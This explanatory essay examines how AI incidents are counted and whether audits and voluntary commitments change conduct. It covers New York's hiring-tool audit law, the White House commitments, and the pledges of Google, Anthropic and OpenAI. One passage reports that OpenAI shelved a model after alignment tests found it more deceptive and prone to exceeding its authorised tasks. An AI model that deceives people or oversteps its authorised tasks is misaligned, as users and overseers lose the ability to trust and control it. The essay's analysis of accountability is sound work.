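The assumptions are invented, but the count is equally consistent with all of them. An increase in total harm matters even if each use has become safer, because more people need help. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire might reasonably care about the total, but anyone checking whether safety measures work needs the rate of harm per use.

#### The denominator

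To calculate an incident rate for a kind of AI system, researchers need to know how often people used it. For a hiring tool, a suitable denominator is the number of applications it scored. For a chatbot, it might be the number of conversations, and for a self-driving car, the kilometres driven. Companies hold most of these figures and seldom publish them. Dividing all incidents by all uses of AI would help little, because millions of harmless requests to rewrite an email would hide the incident rate of a dangerous medical system.

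For the numerator, editors would also have to grade incidents by severity and by the number of people harmed, and the share of incidents that gets recorded would have to stay roughly constant. A legal duty to report serious incidents would help, though the count would jump when the duty began, simply because more companies were reporting.

An employer can calculate a complaint rate more easily for its own hiring tool. Suppose it received 12 complaints about wrongful rejections from 3,000 applicants last year, and 18 from 9,000 this year. Complaints have risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 4 per 1,000 applicants to 2. Before concluding that the tool has improved, the employer should check whether it has made complaining harder, for example by removing the contact address from its rejection letters. Regular checks on a random sample of low-scoring applications would be a better measure,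 because they would also find mistakes that nobody complained about.

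## Whether audits and public commitments change conduct

An employer can calculate the complaint rate for its own hiring tool, but applicants have to trust the figure it reports. In an audit, someone else examines a system or organisation against a stated standard. In a public commitment, an organisation says what it will do, so people can object if it does something else. New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since 2023, and several AI companies have recently had to decide whether to keep a promise that had become expensive. These cases provide some evidence of whether audits or public commitments change what organisations do.

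### What an audit can reveal, and what it can spoil

In the 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, O'Neill argues that an audit supports trust only if it reveals whether an organisation deserves to be trusted. An audit that encourages people to trust an untrustworthy organisation is not worth having.

A good audit gives managers a reason to behave well, because a bad report has consequences, and gives people without expertise some evidence for deciding whom to trust. An audit that does one may not do the other. O'Neill describes medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The signature protects the doctor from liability but doesn't help the patient judge whether to trust the doctor.

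Checking can also damage the work being checked. When officials judge schools by exam results, teachers have a strong incentive to teach whatever raises the results. Staff who have to fill in forms may end up, as O'Neill puts it, "watching the boxes and not the patient". A vendor that has to report how its hiring tool treats men and women has a reason to adjust the tool until those figures look good, but no new reason to find out how the tool treats people with disabilities.

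O'Neill also points out that public trust declined over the same decades in which accountability systems grew, and suspects that more accountability was the wrong remedy. This is the weakest part of the lecture. Scandals such as the collapse of the energy company Enron could have both lowered trust and led to more audits. And given O'Neill's own doubts about polls, a fall in reported trust cannot show that audits failed to improve conduct.

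### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of a compulsory audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first government to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for employers whose tools fall under the law:

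- every year, an independent auditor calculates the tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity
- the employer publishes a summary of the results on its website
- the employer tells applicants in New York that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses

Applicants may ask for a different assessment, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

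The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties. An employer that tells its recruiters the score matters most needs an audit, but it wouldn't need one if it told them to give the score and work experience equal weight.

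Each employer decides which description fits, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 300 applications may rely on the score far more than the employer's written policy suggests.

#### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had collected 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

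The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Only 26 employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

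Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning level in American employment law. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This is what one would expect to see if employers hid bad results, but it does not prove that they do.

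#### Inside the audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law by early November 2024, and found 116. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

That seems to contradict the nine low ratios out of 386, but an audit contains many ratios. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports had about 30 each. If every ratio had the same small chance of being low, and the ratios were independent, the chance of at least one low ratio in a report would be:

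1 − (1 − 9/386)³⁰ ≈ 51%

Real ratios are not independent, and the two studies counted audits differently, so the close match is partly luck. Still, an employer could truthfully say that nearly all of its ratios were above 0.8 even if a critic correctly pointed out that most audits contained a warning sign.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies between:

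*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

If a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group, that group's selection rate would be 45%. If the most successful group's rate was 50%, the published ratio would be 0.9. There might also be 100 applicants of unknown race, whom this ratio leaves out. If they all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected every one, that group's rate would be 30% and its ratio 0.6. If the tool selected all of them instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

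Under this extreme assumption, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. That share falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the others. The researchers claim only that these results are consistent with the published figures, not that either assumption is true.

Some audits barely tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applications, and 16% of the reports used such data. In some cases the auditor generated the scores at random. Random scores usually look fair to every group, whatever the real tool does.

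These auditors may have followed the rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

#### The auditors of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of Local Law 144 and called New York City's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

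New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had not used its own workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies were on the list because researchers had already found their audits online, so even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that had not published an audit.

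DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those refusals matter more than most of the recommendations it accepted, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

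Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers are worried. There is better evidence that the department is changing. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department also has more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm expects the department to scrutinise algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their hiring tools now.

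### Why the law produced so few audits

Several choices in the law's design made silence easy for employers:

| Design choice | Consequence | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law applies | Nobody can tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the score gets |
| The duties fall on employers, not vendors | Auditors often cannot examine the model or its training data | Employers' contracts could oblige vendors to give auditors access |
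| The law sets no pass mark | An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool | A minimum ratio, or a duty to investigate low ones |
| Each employer publishes on its own website | Audits are hard to find, and some employers replace old ones | A public archive to which every employer must send its audits |
| Enforcement relies on complaints | Applicants who don't know about a tool don't report it | Routine checks by the city |

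A minimum impact ratio could rule out the more accurate of two tools, since greater accuracy can lower the ratio. A duty to investigate low ratios instead would avoid this, but someone would have to check that the investigation was serious.

Publishing a bad result is also risky for an employer. Local Law 144 allows a low ratio, but an applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. Suppose that publishing a ratio of 0.7 would raise the chance of a $2 million lawsuit by five percentage points, an expected cost of $100,000. The largest fine for one violation that lasts a whole year is:

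365 × $1,500 = $547,500

An employer that cared only about money would publish if it thought the chance of that fine was more than about 18% ($100,000 ÷ $547,500). The chance was probably much lower, because the department waited for complaints and misplaced most of them. The lawsuit figures are invented, but Wright and colleagues suspect lawyers reason this way.

The law did change some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law may do the most good by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need such a tool. No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because employers do not have to report how their human recruiters treat different groups. An employer that abandoned its tool may not have become fairer.

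The audits served neither of their purposes well by O'Neill's standard. Employers had a financial reason to hide bad results, and none of the reports that Wright and colleagues read explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply.

### Promises to the White House

Local Law 144 at least threatens employers with a fine. AI companies have made many promises that carry no penalty at all. In July 2023 seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised to:

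- test their systems before release, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- let outsiders report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish their systems' abilities and limits
- research the risks to society
- use AI to address major social problems

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public statements and actions of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five averaged about 54%.

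A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description of their defences would help attackers. But the public has little reason to believe a promise that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. For example, an independent security firm could confirm that a company meets a published standard without describing its defences.

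The wording makes scoring difficult too. A company that promises to "invest" in cybersecurity has kept its word if it spends anything at all.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such testing. To find out whether the commitments changed companies' conduct, researchers would have to compare that conduct before and after signing, or compare signatories with similar companies that never signed.

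### Three promises that met a cost

A company can easily keep a promise to do what it already wants to do. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each faced a choice where keeping to a stated limit meant giving something up.

#### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

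Google's pledge seems to have had some effect. The company let its Maven contract end, and in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required government certifications.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

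Human Rights Watch objected that a leading company had abandoned limits it had set for itself, and said this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

Google's reasons support working with democratic armed forces more clearly than they support removing the whole list of uses it had ruled out. Competition between countries doesn't explain why a company would no longer rule out surveillance that breaks international norms. Google could have kept that commitment and rewritten the one about weapons. The new wording is also harder to test, because an outsider can often tell whether a product is a weapon but not whether its oversight is "appropriate".

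#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Its new policy puts more weight on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

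The argument about competitors has some merit. If five companies pose equal risks and one stops, the total risk falls by at most a fifth, while that company alone bears the losses from stopping. The risk falls by less if its customers and researchers move to the other four. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, provided each company can check what the others are doing.

But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause. A promise to pause alone means something only when rivals keep going. If the promise was always going to end once rivals pressed ahead, Anthropic should have said so when it took credit for it.

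On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week.

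The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may agree on little beyond the charge of inconsistency. The charge doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, several of which never promised to pause alone. A company that makes an ambitious promise and drops it will attract more criticism than one that promised nothing, so companies have a reason to promise less. Hawley called this over-caution a "clean-hands" vice.

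#### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

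A company that cared only about appearances would probably have released the model, because few outsiders would have known about the test results. OpenAI lost time in a competitive market, although it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

OpenAI may have held the model back for commercial reasons rather than out of a commitment to safety. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a business customer might cancel its contract after one serious incident. The decision shows that failed alignment tests can stop a release, but not that OpenAI would hold back a model that was reliable for its customers and dangerous to others.

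Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI writes and applies its own standards. Since April 2025 its safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Adjusting the requirements under these conditions would be more honest than weakening them silently, but OpenAI would be the judge of whether it had met the conditions.

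A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally. The outside assessors who now work with OpenAI could check whether it does so, if that falls within their agreed scope.

### What companies' words can show

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo examined how OpenAI wrote about ethics from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words in 424 articles from its website and studied its research publications, then read the passages that mentioned ethics.

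Only 16 of the articles, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024 the articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times, and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article that mentioned ethics most often was about the appointment of a compliance chief who had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. The research publications used ethics-related words more often, in 31 of 180 cases, particularly when OpenAI wrote them with outside partners.

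Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI recast ethical questions as matters of safety and risk, which favours technical staff and marginalises the people affected. They call the results significant ethics washing.

The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Ethics washing means using ethical statements to gain a good reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct, so the term doesn't fit a company that hardly mentions ethics very well. "Safety washing" would be a closer description, but researchers would have to compare what OpenAI wrote about safety with what it did to establish that. Wilfley and colleagues recommend such comparisons as future research.

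Word counts can also mislead. In 2017 and 2018 OpenAI used the word "policy" very often, but mostly as a technical term for the rule that determines a trained program's actions. The counts are totals for each year, so some of the growth in "safety" may reflect more articles. A company can also write about unequal treatment of women without using the word "ethics".

Word choice may affect which problems get attention. If an employer discusses its hiring tool only in terms of "risk", its staff may think about lawsuits and security breaches before they ask whether the tool is fair to someone who trained abroad.

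### Judging the charge of ethics washing

Metzinger made the charge in 2019 against the EU guidelines he had helped write. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract, he calls them "deliberately vague" and says that, in the story of trustworthy AI, ethical debate served as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. His account of the compromises deserves weight because he took part in the negotiations. But if the guidelines were an attempt to avoid binding rules, they failed, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Critics have a stronger argument about delay, because the EU later postponed the Act's duties for hiring tools.

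A broken or abandoned promise can look the same from outside whatever the cause. Someone who alleges ethics washing should consider three possibilities, each of which would leave different evidence:

- insincerity: the organisation never meant to keep the promise, so it assigned no staff or money to it, or planned the opposite in private
- difficulty: it tried and failed, so there are budgets, unsuccessful tests and people who worked on the problem
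- changed circumstances: something happened that it could not reasonably have foreseen, and it changed only the part of the promise that the event affected

Google probably meant its weapons pledge in 2018, since it gave up work that the pledge put in doubt. Circumstances had changed by 2025, but Google removed more of the pledge than those changes required. Anthropic said that its commitment was difficult to keep because its tests were inconclusive, and that circumstances had changed. The difficulty is believable, but the change it described was increased competition, which was foreseeable. Neither case shows that the company was insincere from the start, but the criticism still matters because people who relied on the promises lost their protection.

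More information is needed to explain why some New York employers published nothing. Some of them may be hiding bad results, and others may not use a hiring tool.

An organisation's motives for making a public commitment are hard to establish, so it is more useful to examine the commitment itself. The relevant questions are whether people could say beforehand what would count as breaking it, whether outsiders can find out if it was broken, and whether the organisation loses anything by abandoning it.

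| Commitment | Measurable beforehand? | Can outsiders check? | Costly to abandon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York employers: publish a yearly audit | Yes, once it is clear that the law applies | They can see a published audit, but cannot interpret a missing one | A fine, but so far a small chance of one |
| 16 companies: protect unreleased model weights | Barely; the promise sets no level of security | Rarely | Almost nothing |
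| Google: no AI for weapons | Mostly, though general-purpose software is hard to classify | Partly; some military work is secret | Criticism and unhappy staff |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Partly; thresholds required judgement | They can see changes to the policy, but not most test results | Damage to a reputation for safety |
| OpenAI: no release below its alignment standards | Only if it fixed the pass marks before testing | Outside assessors might; the public has OpenAI's account | Little, if nobody outside knows the results |

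None of these commitments does well on all three questions. OpenAI acted on one of the weakest and Google abandoned one of the clearer ones, so how clearly a promise is written does not determine how a company behaves. But a clear promise lets people see when a company retreats from it. People could criticise Google and Anthropic because both had written down a limit, whereas a company that quietly weakened its cybersecurity would face no such criticism.

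An employer could write a better commitment for its hiring tool by promising to publish the impact ratios and error rates for its own vacancies every March, whatever the results, along with the number of applicants whose group it doesn't know. The auditor would send the report directly to a public archive so that the employer could not withhold bad results. If the employer missed the date, or left a ratio below 0.8 unexplained for three months, it would have to stop using the tool until a recruiter had reread every application the tool had rejected since the last report. Because that would be expensive, the employer's managers would have to decide before signing whether they were willing to do it.
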